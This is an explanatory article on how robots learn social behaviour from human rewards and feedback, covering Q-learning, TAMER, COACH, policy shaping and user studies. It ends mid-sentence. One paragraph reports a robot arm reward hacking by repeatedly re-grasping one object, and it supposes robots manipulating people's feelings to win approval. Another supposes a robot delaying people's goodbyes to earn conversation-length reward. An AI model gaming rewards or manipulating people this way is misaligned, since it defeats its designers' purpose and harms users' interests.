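# Teaching Robots Social Behaviour Through Human Feedback and Positive Reinforcement

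## Feedback, reward and social behaviour in robots

A social robot is a physical robot that interacts and communicates with people and has to follow social norms as it does so. Engineers can program its social behaviour in advance, and the robot can also learn from the reactions of people around it. They may stroke it, praise it, smile at it, push its arm aside or rate what it did, and a program converts each reaction into information about how the robot should behave. The field borrows from animal training, the psychology of conditioning and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error.

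*Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (Akalin and Loutfi, 2021) describes an experiment in which Barraquand and Crowley gave Sony's robot dog AIBO two behaviours, barking and playing. A teacher caressed the dog to approve of what it had just done and tapped it to disapprove. Touch sensors detected the contact, and the program made the dog more likely to repeat behaviours that were followed by a caress.

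### From a stroke to a change of behaviour

Suppose the owner of a robot dog comes home. The information from the dog's sensors at that moment (a person at the door, a voice, the time since the last touch) makes up the *state*. Barking and playing are the *actions*. After each action, the program records a number called the *reward*, for example 1 for a stroke, −1 for a tap and 0 for no touch. Because this number represents a person's approval or disapproval, it is a *human reward*. The *policy* is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the reward over time.

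The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts relative to immediate reward. At 0.8, an immediate stroke counts as 1, one a step later as 0.8, and one two steps later as 0.64. At 0, the robot considers only the reward that comes straight after the action.

Q-learning, the method that Akalin and Loutfi met most often in social robotics, keeps a value for every pair of state and action. The value, Q, is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the robot takes that action in that state. After each action the program corrects the estimate:

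new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best Q in the next state − old Q)

The term in brackets is the difference between what the robot has just experienced and what the old value predicted. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much each difference changes the estimate.

Let the program value barking at the door at 0.4 and playing at 0.2. The dog plays, and the owner strokes it and sits down beside it, which creates a new state whose best action has a value of 0.5. With γ at 0.8 and α at 0.5, the value of playing becomes

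0.2 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.8

Playing now has a value of 0.8 and barking 0.4, so a policy that picks the higher value will choose playing the next time the owner comes home. A tap would have lowered the value of playing to −0.2. If the owner had done nothing, it would still have risen to 0.3, because playing led to a promising situation. The rule treats silence as a reward of zero, which usually changes the estimate, raising or lowering it depending on the values already in the table.

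The dog initially valued barking more highly than play, so if it had always taken the action it valued most, it would have kept barking and never learned that its owner preferred play. A robot therefore has to *explore* by trying actions that do not look best at the moment. In a common scheme, it takes a random action with some small probability and the best-known action the rest of the time. The programmer may lower that probability as learning goes on. While the robot explores, its owner must put up with some behaviour that the robot has no evidence they will like.

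### Positive reinforcement and the engineer's reward

People often describe this process as positive reinforcement, a term that psychologists define more strictly than "reward". Athabasca University's *Concept Definition* gives three conditions: a consequence follows the behaviour and depends on it; the behaviour becomes more likely; and it becomes more likely because, and only because, the consequence depended on it. The third condition is the hardest to meet, since a robot dog may bark more often after a week of strokes only because its random exploration happened to produce more barking. One way to rule this out is to compare it with a second dog that receives just as many strokes at arbitrary moments.

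The words "positive" and "negative" are confusing here. IUPAC's *reinforcement*, a glossary entry from the international chemists' union, defines reinforcement as positive when it uses a desirable stimulus and negative when it removes or withholds an adverse one. Both kinds make a behaviour more likely, whereas punishment makes it less likely. A tap that makes barking rarer is therefore a punishment, not negative reinforcement, even though the program records it as a negative number.

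In engineering, a reward is a number in a learning rule, and it counts as a reward once the program records it, even if behaviour doesn't change. Psychologists, however, can call stroking a robot a reinforcer only after seeing that it made the preceding behaviour more frequent. A reward can therefore fail to reinforce, for instance when the learning rate is too low to change behaviour. People can also reinforce behaviour without meaning to teach it. If the program records laughter as a reward of 1, an owner who laughs when the robot carries off a slipper makes the robot more likely to do it again.

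Work on a block-stacking robot arm at Johns Hopkins University shows how loosely people use the vocabulary of reward. *Good Robot!* (Hundt, Killeen and colleagues, 2019) was inspired by the training of a dog, Spot, who gets treats for partial success and no treat for a relapse. Professional Engineering's *Good robot! Researchers use dog training methods to teach bot new tricks* described the robot as having learned like a dog. However, the reward came from a program rather than from a person's approval. The program calculated it from whether the gripper's sensor detected a successful grasp, whether a push had moved anything, and how high the stack was. A grasp or a placement had a weight of 1 and a push 0.1. In one version, the program multiplied this weight by the share of the task completed, and gave no reward if the action had undone earlier progress. Placing the third block of a four-block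 stack thus earned 1 × 3/4 = 0.75, and a grasp that toppled the stack earned nothing.

After 20,000 practice actions in simulation, the arm built a stack of four in every real-world trial. Success depended heavily on the reward values the engineers chose. In one simulated set-up, 99% of trials succeeded when a push earned a reward of 0.1, but only 27% did when it earned 1. These results are evidence only about computed rewards. An owner will not supervise 20,000 practice actions, and good manners cannot be measured with a sensor like the one in the gripper.

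### What makes behaviour social

Social behaviour in a robot includes how close it comes to a person, whether and how it greets them, where it looks, which gestures it makes, when it speaks or stays quiet, what jokes it tells and how it encourages someone who is struggling. Akalin and Loutfi adopt Bartneck and Forlizzi's definition, which says that a social robot should follow the norms expected by the people it interacts with. These expectations differ from person to person and change over time.

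The main difficulty with writing social behaviour as rules is that the right behaviour depends on the person and the situation. "Stay 1.2 metres away" may suit a stranger in a corridor, but it fails with someone who is hard of hearing or who wants to hand the robot a cup. The programmer can add exceptions, but Akalin and Loutfi point out that writing rules by hand becomes laborious when needs and preferences keep shifting, and that people sometimes cannot explain why they behave as they do, so the programmer has no rule to write. A learning robot can in principle have a separate policy for each person. With rules, however, the robot does the same thing every time, which may matter more than tact for a safety distance.

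Social behaviour is hard to score automatically. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that for many real problems, defining a valid reward is as hard as solving the problem, and that a true reward function may not exist when success can be judged only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences. Designers who still want an automatic score have to choose a proxy, such as the length of a conversation, but a robot rewarded for long conversations would gain by delaying people who were trying to say goodbye. Human feedback is attractive because it comes from the people whose expectations define success.

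### Kinds of feedback

People give *explicit* feedback in order to teach, with a button press, a pat or the word "good". In a study by Ritschel and colleagues that Akalin and Loutfi review, people pressed buttons worth 1 or −1 to tell a robot whether they liked its way of speaking. *Implicit* feedback is a spontaneous reaction, such as a smile, a frown or a step back, that the robot treats as an evaluation. Explicit feedback is easier to interpret, but it takes effort, and teachers get bored. Implicit feedback requires no extra effort, though Akalin and Loutfi warn that social signals do not change suddenly, which can slow learning considerably.

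Types of feedback also differ in the information they give the robot. For example, when a robot greets its owner by waving both arms, she may evaluate the greeting ("that was nice"), from which the robot learns how good the action was but not what else it could have done. She may instead give guidance ("just nod"), which specifies an action. She may push an arm down while it is moving, and the robot can work out from this *physical correction* how it should have moved. Or she may watch two greetings and say which she prefers. This *preference comparison* spares her from scoring either greeting, but the robot cannot learn from it whether both were poor.

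The main natural channels for these messages are touch, speech and emotional expression. Touch sensors register contact reliably but can convey only a few different messages, and Akalin and Loutfi noted in 2021 that researchers had made little use of them for reward. Speech can carry an evaluation, an instruction or a comparison, if the robot understands it. Facial expressions and laughter mostly convey evaluation, often unintentionally. Many studies avoid having to interpret these signals by giving people a tablet or buttons.

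### Signal, judgement and interest

Metz and colleagues treat all feedback as a measurement that the system must translate into something it can learn from. The system often uses this to train a *reward model*, a function that predicts how a person would evaluate a behaviour. The measurement's meaning depends on the person's knowledge and tiredness, what the interface allows her to express, and what the robot is doing at the time.

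It helps to distinguish the signal a robot receives from the person's judgement and her interest. The *signal* is what the sensor records, such as two seconds of pressure on a robot dog's head. The *judgement* is what the person meant to express, such as that she enjoyed the game. Her *interest* is what is good for her, which at one in the morning may be sleep. When all three agree, a robot that learns from the signal serves her well. But a child who leans on the dog's head produces the signal without any judgement. An owner who sincerely approves of another game when she needs sleep expresses a judgement that conflicts with her interest, and a better touch sensor would not detect the conflict.

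Some designers try to base the reward on a direct measure of the person's interests instead of the person's judgement of the robot. In another study in the survey by Akalin and Loutfi, Ritschel and colleagues built a robot nutrition adviser and used a smart scale to help calculate its reward from the calories and quantity of the drink a person selected. The reward did not depend on whether the person liked the robot. It was still only an indirect measure of the person's interests, because the scale does not measure whether the person needed the calories or had another drink elsewhere.

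Reward hacking is earning high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. An early version of the block-stacking arm did this because it earned reward for each successful grasp or placement, regardless of progress. Hundt and colleagues report that in one run the arm kept picking up the same object and putting it back in the same spot. It succeeded in 99% of its grasps but did not complete a single trial. They fixed the problem by giving no reward for actions that undid progress, which was possible because a camera can see the stack. When a person provides the reward, the robot could also engage in social reward hacking, in which it manipulates the person's feelings to gain approval at the expense of their longer-term interests.

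### From robot shaping to language models

Animal trainers have long taught difficult behaviour by *shaping*, which means rewarding rough approximations first and then only closer ones. In the 1990s Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti applied the idea to machines and called it robot shaping, although the trainer in their experiments was usually a program. In 2002 Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues tried clicker training on AIBO. A dog trainer first pairs the click with food, so that the click can then mark the exact moment the dog does the right thing. For a robot, this eases *credit assignment*, the problem of deciding which earlier action a piece of feedback was about. It is less clear whether the clicker gives dog trainers an advantage. Gilchrist, Gunter and colleagues (2021), in *The click is not the trick*, taught new tasks to untrained dogs and found no method of positive reinforcement significantly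 more effective than another.

Sony's robot dog AIBO was for some years the natural choice for such experiments. Ullerstam and Mizukawa (2004), in *Teaching robots behavior patterns by using reinforcement learning*, taught it sequences of behaviour through a remote control. *Training AIBO like a dog* (Seiji and Tomohiro, 2004) examined how the robot learned what its owner's commands meant while the owner learned how to give them. Sony also sold a version of the idea to the public. According to the text in ManualsLib's *AIBO is a robot. Why does it have to be educated?*, an AIBO will grow sociable if its owner talks and plays with it a lot, and independent if its owner prefers to watch.

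Later researchers gave the human teacher a more formal role, as in TAMER, a 2009 algorithm that learns to predict a trainer's approval. Neural networks then allowed robots to learn from camera images instead of a short list of states. The largest change came from outside robotics, when developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, began to train them on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. Roboticists now use such models to generate what a social robot says and sometimes to choose what it does. Strangers have therefore already shaped such a robot's manners when it arrives, and its owner's feedback has to build on theirs. Metz and colleagues imagined something similar in 2024, a household robot that comes with general training but must still learn where a particular family keeps its things and which habits the family cannot stand.

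## How live approval and disapproval become a policy

When an owner presses "good" on a remote control, the robot receives a number and the time of the press, but not her reason. She may have meant that the robot's greeting was right, better than usual, or one of several she would accept. The designer of the learning algorithm has to choose one of these interpretations in advance, because it determines how the number changes the robot's policy.

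Q-learning, the method that taught the imaginary robot dog to play, treats each press as reward to accumulate. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, point out that this requires the teacher to keep careful track of the rewards she gives. Suppose a robot knocks over a vase and then clears up nicely. The teacher has to punish the accident by more than her total praise for the clearing up, or the robot will gain reward overall by breaking vases. Few people keep track of these totals, and a robot that accumulates praise can get stuck repeating the actions that earn it. Three algorithms, TAMER, COACH and policy shaping, instead treat a press as a comment on the robot's behaviour, but each interprets the comment differently.

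### TAMER: a full judgement of recent behaviour

TAMER stands for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, based it on the idea that a person watching a robot already considers the long-term effects of an action when she judges it. Her feedback is therefore a complete judgement of the action, and she gives it soon afterwards. The robot can treat this feedback as a label on what it has just done and learn from it through ordinary supervised learning, in which a program fits a model to examples.

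The algorithm has three modules. The credit assigner works out which action, in which state, the press was about. The supervised learner uses the resulting examples to fit a reward model, R_H(s, a), which predicts the human reward for taking action a in state s. The action selector then looks up the prediction for every available action and takes the highest:

a = argmax R_H(s, a)

For example, a robot in a hallway might predict a reward of 0.2 for moving closer to a visitor and 0.1 for staying where it is. It moves closer, and its owner presses "bad", worth −1. The error is −1 − 0.2 = −1.2. If the program corrects half the error, the prediction for moving closer falls to −0.4, so the robot will stay put next time. The owner's disapproval has made the robot try something else without the random actions that Q-learning needs. Knox and Stone found that this greedy rule explored enough for many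 tasks, although it can fail if the trainer does not know that a better action exists.

Choosing greedily amounts to setting the discount factor to 0. The trainer is assumed to have already considered where an action will lead, so she has to convey the right action in each situation, such as turning left at a particular corner, and cannot just reward the robot for arriving. Algorithms that take future reward into account could learn from the arrival alone, but they have problems in tasks with a fixed end because people's reward is generally positive. Knox and Stone (2014) reduced these problems by making the tasks continuous.

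In early tests on a computer screen, nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and nineteen trained it to drive a simulated car out of a valley. The four car trainers without a background in computer science did at least as well as the others. In Tetris, TAMER was clearing about 66 lines per game by the third game. Other algorithms cleared hundreds of thousands, but only after thousands of games. Learning from so few attempts makes TAMER attractive for social robots, whose owners will tolerate only a few bad greetings.

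### Deciding which action a press was about

People need time to judge what the robot did and respond. If the robot has started a new action by then, the program may attribute the feedback to the wrong action. TAMER handles this with a probability distribution over the delay. The credit for each action is the probability that the trainer was reacting to something that happened during that action.

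Suppose a trainer presses "good" at 10.0 seconds, and the designer assumes that her reaction delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. On that assumption, whatever she liked happened between 9.2 and 9.8 seconds. The robot was turning until 9.5 seconds and moving forward after that, so each action fills 0.3 of the 0.6 seconds and gets half the credit. If the robot had switched at 9.7 seconds, turning would have received five sixths of the credit and moving forward one sixth.

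Knox and Stone's 2009 program uses these shares to predict the value of the press. If its estimates are 0.4 for turning and 0 for moving forward, it predicts 0.2 for an equal mixture of the two. A press worth 1 leaves an error of 0.8, so the program raises both estimates. If she liked only the turn, it has wrongly raised the estimate for moving forward. The program can use later presses to work out which action she liked, provided the two actions do not always occur together.

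Trainers can label a robot's actions more easily when it makes decisions slowly. In Knox and Stone's experience, they have enough time to label each action when decisions are several seconds apart, but not when the robot makes several decisions per second. Designers can therefore give trainers more time by making each action longer, although the robot then moves somewhat less smoothly.

### Five behaviours for a robot called Nexi

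In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (2013), Knox, Stone and Breazeal moved TAMER from on-screen tasks to Nexi, a wheeled social robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They describe this as the first time a robot was taught purely through human reward that the trainer could give freely. In an earlier project, the trainer had followed a fixed procedure for when to reward and punish.

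The trainer taught Nexi to move in relation to an object he could carry around the room. Infrared motion-capture cameras located the robot and the object, and the program reduced the scene to the object's distance and angle from the robot. Nexi could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. Moving forward and staying still each lasted 1.5 seconds, and a turn lasted 2.5 seconds. At its intended speeds, Nexi could move forward at most about 11 centimetres or turn at most about 21 degrees before the next decision.

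The trainer gave feedback with a presentation remote. One button gave a reward of 1 and another gave −1. A third switched learning on and off, so that he could watch the robot perform without teaching it. A fourth stopped the training and made the robot stand still, to prevent collisions. The program assumed a feedback delay spread evenly over 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, as in the calculation above.

To predict the reward for turning left, the program looked up earlier occasions when Nexi had turned left with the object in a similar position, and averaged the rewards it had credited to them. It averaged over more of these neighbours as examples accumulated (5 of 25, or 10 of 100), so that one mistaken press would affect the prediction less. It also shrank the rewards from less similar positions towards zero. Otherwise, a few early punishments for turning left might have stopped Nexi from turning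 left anywhere. When several actions had the same predicted reward, the robot repeated its last one, which reduced confusing changes.

With this one program, the trainer taught five behaviours separately. He changed only the feedback he gave and the way he moved the object.

| Behaviour | What Nexi had to do | Active training | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Face the object, approach it and stop just in front of it | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
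| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 2 feet (60 cm) away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until the object was behind it, without moving forward | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still with the object close in front, and otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
| Magnetic control | Move as if an object behind its back were repelling it | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

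The trainer taught "go to" first. By the time he taught the other four behaviours, he had half a day more experience and a better teaching strategy, so the longer time for "go to" does not mean that it was the hardest.

Most of the failed sessions went wrong because the trainer did not know what the robot, Nexi, perceived. When the object left the cameras' range, the program kept using its last known position. If Nexi then responded badly to the object's actual position, the trainer punished it, but the program recorded the punishment as a response to the old position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the system lost track of the object. After that, the trainer taught the remaining four behaviours in consecutive successful sessions.

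The start of each action caused similar confusion. Nexi needed time to accelerate after each change of action, so the program registered a turn before the trainer could see it. Knox and colleagues chose the long action times so that trainers could see each action for long enough to judge it. They also planned to let people give feedback on actions the robot was about to take. Nexi would signal its intention with its face and body, and the trainer could then disapprove of a harmful action before it happened.

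The study shows that a few minutes of button presses can be enough to teach a physical robot where to stand. The only trainer was the study's first author, who had helped invent the algorithm, so we don't know whether an ordinary owner could do it. Nexi also kept its distance from an object, and nobody asked a person whether the "conversational distance" of 60 centimetres felt comfortable. The tracking failures would probably be worse in a home, where the robot would have to find people with its own sensors and the owner would know even less about what it had missed.

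### COACH: better or worse than usual

TAMER's reward model rates an action in a given state, regardless of how the robot normally behaves. In 2009, Knox and Stone suspected that trainers would be less consistent and would raise their standards as the robot improved. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog.

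Participants in an online experiment had to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the fastest route that avoided the green ones. Each participant was told that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, the "bad" dog walked straight over the green squares, the "alright" dog made a safe detour and the "good" dog took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (a scolding and a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

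Everyone saw the same first step in the last round, but they rated it differently. People who had been watching a bad dog gave it 9.8 on average, those with an alright dog gave it −18.3, and those with a good dog gave it −10.8. The step earned approval when it was an improvement and disapproval otherwise. Earlier studies had found that people give less feedback as training goes on, which could have been due to fatigue, but fatigue cannot explain why the sign of the feedback changed.

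MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback of this kind. Najar and Chetouani (2020) explain in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* that an actor-critic program has one part that holds the policy (the actor) and another that estimates how well things are going (the critic). When an action turns out better than the critic estimated, the program makes that action more likely. COACH replaces the computed critic with the person's feedback.

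The algorithm treats the feedback as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the value of taking the action and V is the value of the robot's usual behaviour in that state. The advantage is positive if the action was better than usual, negative if it was worse and zero if it was typical. After each piece of feedback f, the program changes the numbers θ (theta) that determine the policy π:

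change in θ = α × f × ∇ log π(s, a)

The step size is α. The last term, the gradient of the log policy, is the direction to move θ to make the action just taken more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way.

A robot might greet people by nodding 20% of the time and waving 80% of the time, with θ holding one preference number for each greeting. With softmax, the usual way of turning preferences into probabilities, the gradient after a nod is 0.8 for the nod's number and −0.8 for the wave's. With a step size of 0.5, one "good" adds 0.4 to the nod's number and subtracts 0.4 from the wave's, which raises nodding from 20% to about 36%. If the robot had already been nodding 90% of the time, the same press would have raised nodding only to about 91%. Praise for an established habit changes very little, so the owner can stop giving it.

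A person's standard for good behaviour can also change as the robot learns. She may praise a robot for stopping half a metre away when it used to bump into her knees, then press "bad" for stopping at the same distance once it has learned to stop at one metre. For TAMER, these responses are contradictory labels, but COACH can use both because it treats each one as a judgement of the action relative to the robot's usual behaviour at the time.

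The virtual-dog experiment supports the general idea more than it supports the formula. If feedback equalled the advantage, people would have given the "alright" dog a score near zero for repeating its usual detour, since it was doing no better or worse than before, but they gave it −18.3 on average. They seem to have compared the dog's behaviour both with its past behaviour and with the route they wanted.

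MacGlashan and colleagues also tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. Every 33 milliseconds, the robot chose whether to move forward, move backward, turn either way or do nothing, which was far too fast for anyone to label single actions. The program therefore shifted each button press back by six decisions, or about 0.2 seconds, and used an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent actions, to spread the feedback over earlier actions. For presses worth 1 or −1, the weight of past actions halved in less than half a second. The trainer could also give a reward of 4, and for that the weight took nearly four minutes to halve. That was longer than it took to train any of the behaviours, so this button could reward a whole performance.

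The trainer taught the robot five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. In one, the robot approached a pink ball when the ball was far away and backed off when it was near. In another, the trainer used the ball as a lure, a technique borrowed from animal training. Once the robot had learned to follow the ball, the trainer led it to a cylinder and gave it the large reward. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

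TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours on the same robot but failed at the two that the trainer built up from parts. It also tended to forget. In one demonstration, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball with many rapid presses, which added up to a large reward. When the trainer later praised it once for staying still, the robot moved forward. This happened because TAMER treats a press as the correct value of an action. If the earlier presses had raised its estimate for staying to 5, a single press worth 1 would lower that estimate, possibly below the one for moving. In COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more likely.

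This comparison favours COACH, but the evidence is weak because the trainer was one of COACH's inventors and the results are qualitative. The TurtleBot also used a variant of the update that changes the action preferences directly instead of following the policy gradient. The "convergent" in COACH's name refers to MacGlashan and colleagues' result that the basic update reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals the advantage. However, *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows that COACH can behave sub-optimally with three kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage. The paper also proves that a modified version, E-COACH, converges for all three.

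### Policy shaping: a noisy label of the right action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) proposed a simpler reading of feedback, in which "good" means "that was the right action" and "bad" means "that was the wrong one". The method does not use the size of the reward. It uses how often the labels are correct, which the designer expresses as a reliability C between 0 and 1. A trainer with C = 1 is always right, and one with C = 0.5 is right no more often than chance.

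For each action in each state, the program counts the "good" labels and subtracts the "bad" ones to get a surplus d. The probability that the action is right is

C^d / (C^d + (1 − C)^d)

If C is 0.8 and the owner has approved of a nod three times and disapproved once, d is 2 and the probability is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. A single approval would have given 0.8. With no feedback, or equal numbers of approvals and disapprovals, the probability is 0.5.

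The robot multiplies each action's probability from human feedback by its probability from other rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, based on other rewards alone, it might wave 70% of the time and nod 30% of the time. If feedback gives nodding a probability of 0.94, and waving 0.5 because nobody has commented on it, the robot will now nod about 45% of the time. Griffith and colleagues, however, assume that each state has only one right action. Under that assumption, approval of nodding is also evidence against waving, and the robot would nod about 87% of the time.

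That difference matters for manners, where several greetings may be equally acceptable. An experiment by Cederborg and colleagues suggests that people's feedback allows for such alternatives. They asked 26 volunteers to judge a character's moves in videos of the game Pac-Man, and compared the volunteers' labels with those of a program based on one winning strategy. On one of the two boards, learners scored 426 on average without a teacher, 444 with the program's labels and 462 with the volunteers'. The program had marked good moves as wrong because they did not belong to its strategy, while the volunteers accepted different ways of winning.

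The original tests used only a simulated teacher and no robot. When the teacher labelled every move correctly, policy shaping beat all the rival methods in both Pac-Man and Frogger, a game about crossing a road. When the teacher labelled half the moves and was right 80% of the time, policy shaping still did best in Frogger, but another method beat it in Pac-Man. Griffith and colleagues left credit assignment for future work, so a robot would need something like TAMER's delay calculation before it could count any labels.

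The formula also treats each label as independent, which Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge is an approximation. An owner who misunderstands a situation once will probably misunderstand it again. With C at 0.8, five mistaken approvals in a row would lead the formula to assign a 99.9% probability that the action was right.

### When the person falls silent

People do not give feedback on every action. The volunteers in the Pac-Man study were silent 30% of the time, even though the character paused after each move to let them respond. A robot has to handle such silences too, and algorithms differ in how they do it.

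| Algorithm | Meaning of a press | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | An amount of reward to accumulate | Counts as a reward of 0, which usually changes the estimate |
| TAMER (2009 version) | A full judgement of recent behaviour | No change, and the robot keeps using its reward model |
| COACH | Better or worse than the robot's habit | No change to the policy |
| Policy shaping | A noisy label of the right action | No change to the count of labels, though the robot can still learn from other rewards |

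Ignoring silence is the cautious choice. Knox and Stone reasoned that a silent trainer might have stopped paying attention, or might be satisfied and have finished training. In either case, the robot should keep what it has learned. But if an owner always praises a good greeting and is too polite to criticise a bad one, the robot should treat her silence as evidence that the greeting was bad.

In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues classified 227 participants by how they gave feedback. Of these, 125 usually rewarded correct actions but did not usually punish incorrect ones. Another 93 usually rewarded correct actions and punished incorrect ones. Six mainly punished, and three rarely gave any feedback.

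Their algorithm, SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning), models these strategies. A polite owner might stay silent after 10% of the actions she considers right and 90% of those she considers wrong, and misjudge one action in ten. She would then be silent after 18% of the actions that really are right and 82% of those that are wrong. If the robot thought a greeting had an even chance of being right, her silence should lower that estimate to 18%. If she only ever complained and never praised, her silence should raise the estimate instead.

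A robot does not know in advance which kind of owner it has, so I-SABL, a second version of SABL, infers this from situations in which the right action is already clear. Loftin and colleagues compared the two versions by having people, many of them amateur dog trainers, train an animated dog to chase rats. I-SABL learned the task perfectly in 50% of sessions and SABL in 23%. SABL was set to assume that silence was equally likely after right and wrong actions, so it learned nothing from silence. This makes the comparison a fairly direct test of what a learner gains from interpreting silence. However, the task had only twelve situations and four possible moves, and no delay long enough to confuse the learner.

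The meaning of silence is harder to settle by telling people what it should be. Cederborg and colleagues told half their volunteers that the character would take silence as approval, and their labels were less useful than labels from people given no such instruction. Even so, learners did better when the program counted silence as "good", including when the volunteers had been told that it would mean "bad". This may be peculiar to the videos, in which most moves were better than random ones. A program that marked every move as good also did better than one that marked every move as bad. There would be less reason to count silence as approval for a new robot that often behaves awkwardly.

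### What later research kept

The first extensions replaced hand-picked descriptions of a scene, such as Nexi's distance and angle, with neural networks that could process images. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) did this for TAMER. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) did it for COACH in the video game Minecraft, where the program learned from raw pixels and a trainer's feedback. Researchers have also trained TAMER on facial expressions instead of button presses.

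TAMER's central step, fitting a reward model to people's evaluations, is now standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods that developers use to train language models. In RLHF, the reward model usually learns from comparisons instead of live presses. This is so common that, according to the 2025 revision of Metz and colleagues' survey, people often use "RLHF" to mean learning from preferences. RLHF also hasn't kept TAMER's greedy choice of action, which is based only on the predicted next press. In Metz and colleagues' formulation, the policy maximises the discounted future reward that the model predicts.

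It is less certain how far this applies to robots in 2025 and 2026. The survey covers papers up to 2024, and it attributes the prominence of RLHF to its success with language models. A developer can show someone two finished answers from a language model and wait for her to choose, which avoids the problem of delay. But a robot that comes too close to its owner gets feedback while both are still moving, and its program has to determine which movement the feedback refers to.

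## How people reward robots, and why praise can mislead the learner

TAMER, COACH and policy shaping use a button press in different ways, but they all treat it as feedback on something the robot has already done. People do not always mean it that way. When researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology let people teach a robot by reward, many of the teachers tried to use rewards to tell it what to do next, and they probably meant some of their praise as encouragement.

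### Teaching Sophie to bake a cake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake in a computer game. Andrea Thomaz also reported the study and follow-up experiments in her doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006).

Sophie's kitchen had a shelf, a table and an oven. The robot could move between them, pick things up, put them down and use one object on another. It had to put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. Even this small kitchen had about 10,000 possible states.

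Players dragged the mouse up to send a positive message or down to send a negative one, which gave Sophie a reward between −1 and 1. If they clicked on an object while dragging, the message was about that object. The researchers told players that these messages were feedback and that they could not tell Sophie what to do. Sophie learned by Q-learning, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75, and the program treated messages about objects like any other reward. Disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, gave a reward of −1 and restarted the attempt. Players stopped when they thought Sophie was ready, and the researchers paid them between $5 and $10 depending on how well it then baked alone. All but one player taught Sophie the task.

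Many players used rewards to point to what Sophie should use next. For eight of them, fewer than half of the messages about objects concerned the object Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues also found that 15 of the 18 players praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie was facing the shelf. Sophie had not yet done anything useful with the object, so the praise must have meant "pick that up".

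Q-learning cannot interpret such a message, because it credits the reward to the action just taken. Suppose that all the values are still 0 when Sophie turns to the shelf, and the player then gives the bowl a reward of 1 to get her to pick it up. The value of turning to the shelf rises to 0.3, while the value of picking up the bowl stays at 0.

People respond to intentions outside the laboratory too, for instance when they shout at a dog that is about to do something wrong. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* describes a version of TAMER that lets the robot Nexi learn from feedback on what it intends to do as well as on what it has done.

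Players also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Sophie's improvement cannot fully explain this, because most players already favoured positive rewards in the first quarter of training, well before the robot was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people were trying to motivate Sophie, and several players said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. Players may also have felt ignored and stopped punishing Sophie because it showed no immediate reaction. A later version of the game gave people a separate way to encourage Sophie without commenting on its actions. According to a summary of that work by MacQuarrie (2012), positive and negative rewards then became more even. This suggests that some of the earlier praise had been encouragement and had little to do with the last action.

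Finally, players changed their teaching as they developed ideas about how Sophie learned. Feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to decline, and by the third quarter many players were giving about one reward per action. Some said they had realised, correctly, that their feedback was helping even though Sophie did not react at once. Players also noticed that messages about objects had no special effect, and many stopped sending them. However, Q-learning benefits more from early rewards than from late ones, so players gave the most feedback when it was least useful to the program.

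The sample was small, and software errors interrupted four sessions, so some analyses cover only the 13 people who finished the task. The players rated themselves as fairly experienced with machine learning, averaging 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. If people with that background used reward to give directions despite the instructions, ordinary owners probably will too.

### A way to give directions, and a way to take things back

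Thomaz's follow-up experiments gave people better ways to express what they had been trying to communicate. In one version of the game, players could right-click on an object during a pause before Sophie acted. The program then chose at random among the actions involving that object. Sophie learned the task with fewer actions and failed attempts, both with ordinary players and with an expert who followed a fixed teaching procedure. Akalin and Loutfi note that guidance helps more as the number of states grows, because the robot explores fewer of them.

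Another version changed how Sophie responded to punishment. Thomaz argued that "bad" can mean both that the last action was wrong and that the robot should now fix the situation. When a player gave a reward below −0.25, the program lowered the value of the action as usual, but Sophie also reversed the action if it could. It put down an object it had just picked up, or went back to where it had been. Some actions, such as putting eggs in the bowl, could not be reversed.

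Thomaz tested this undo response with 97 people who played online, some with ordinary Q-learning and the others with the undo version.

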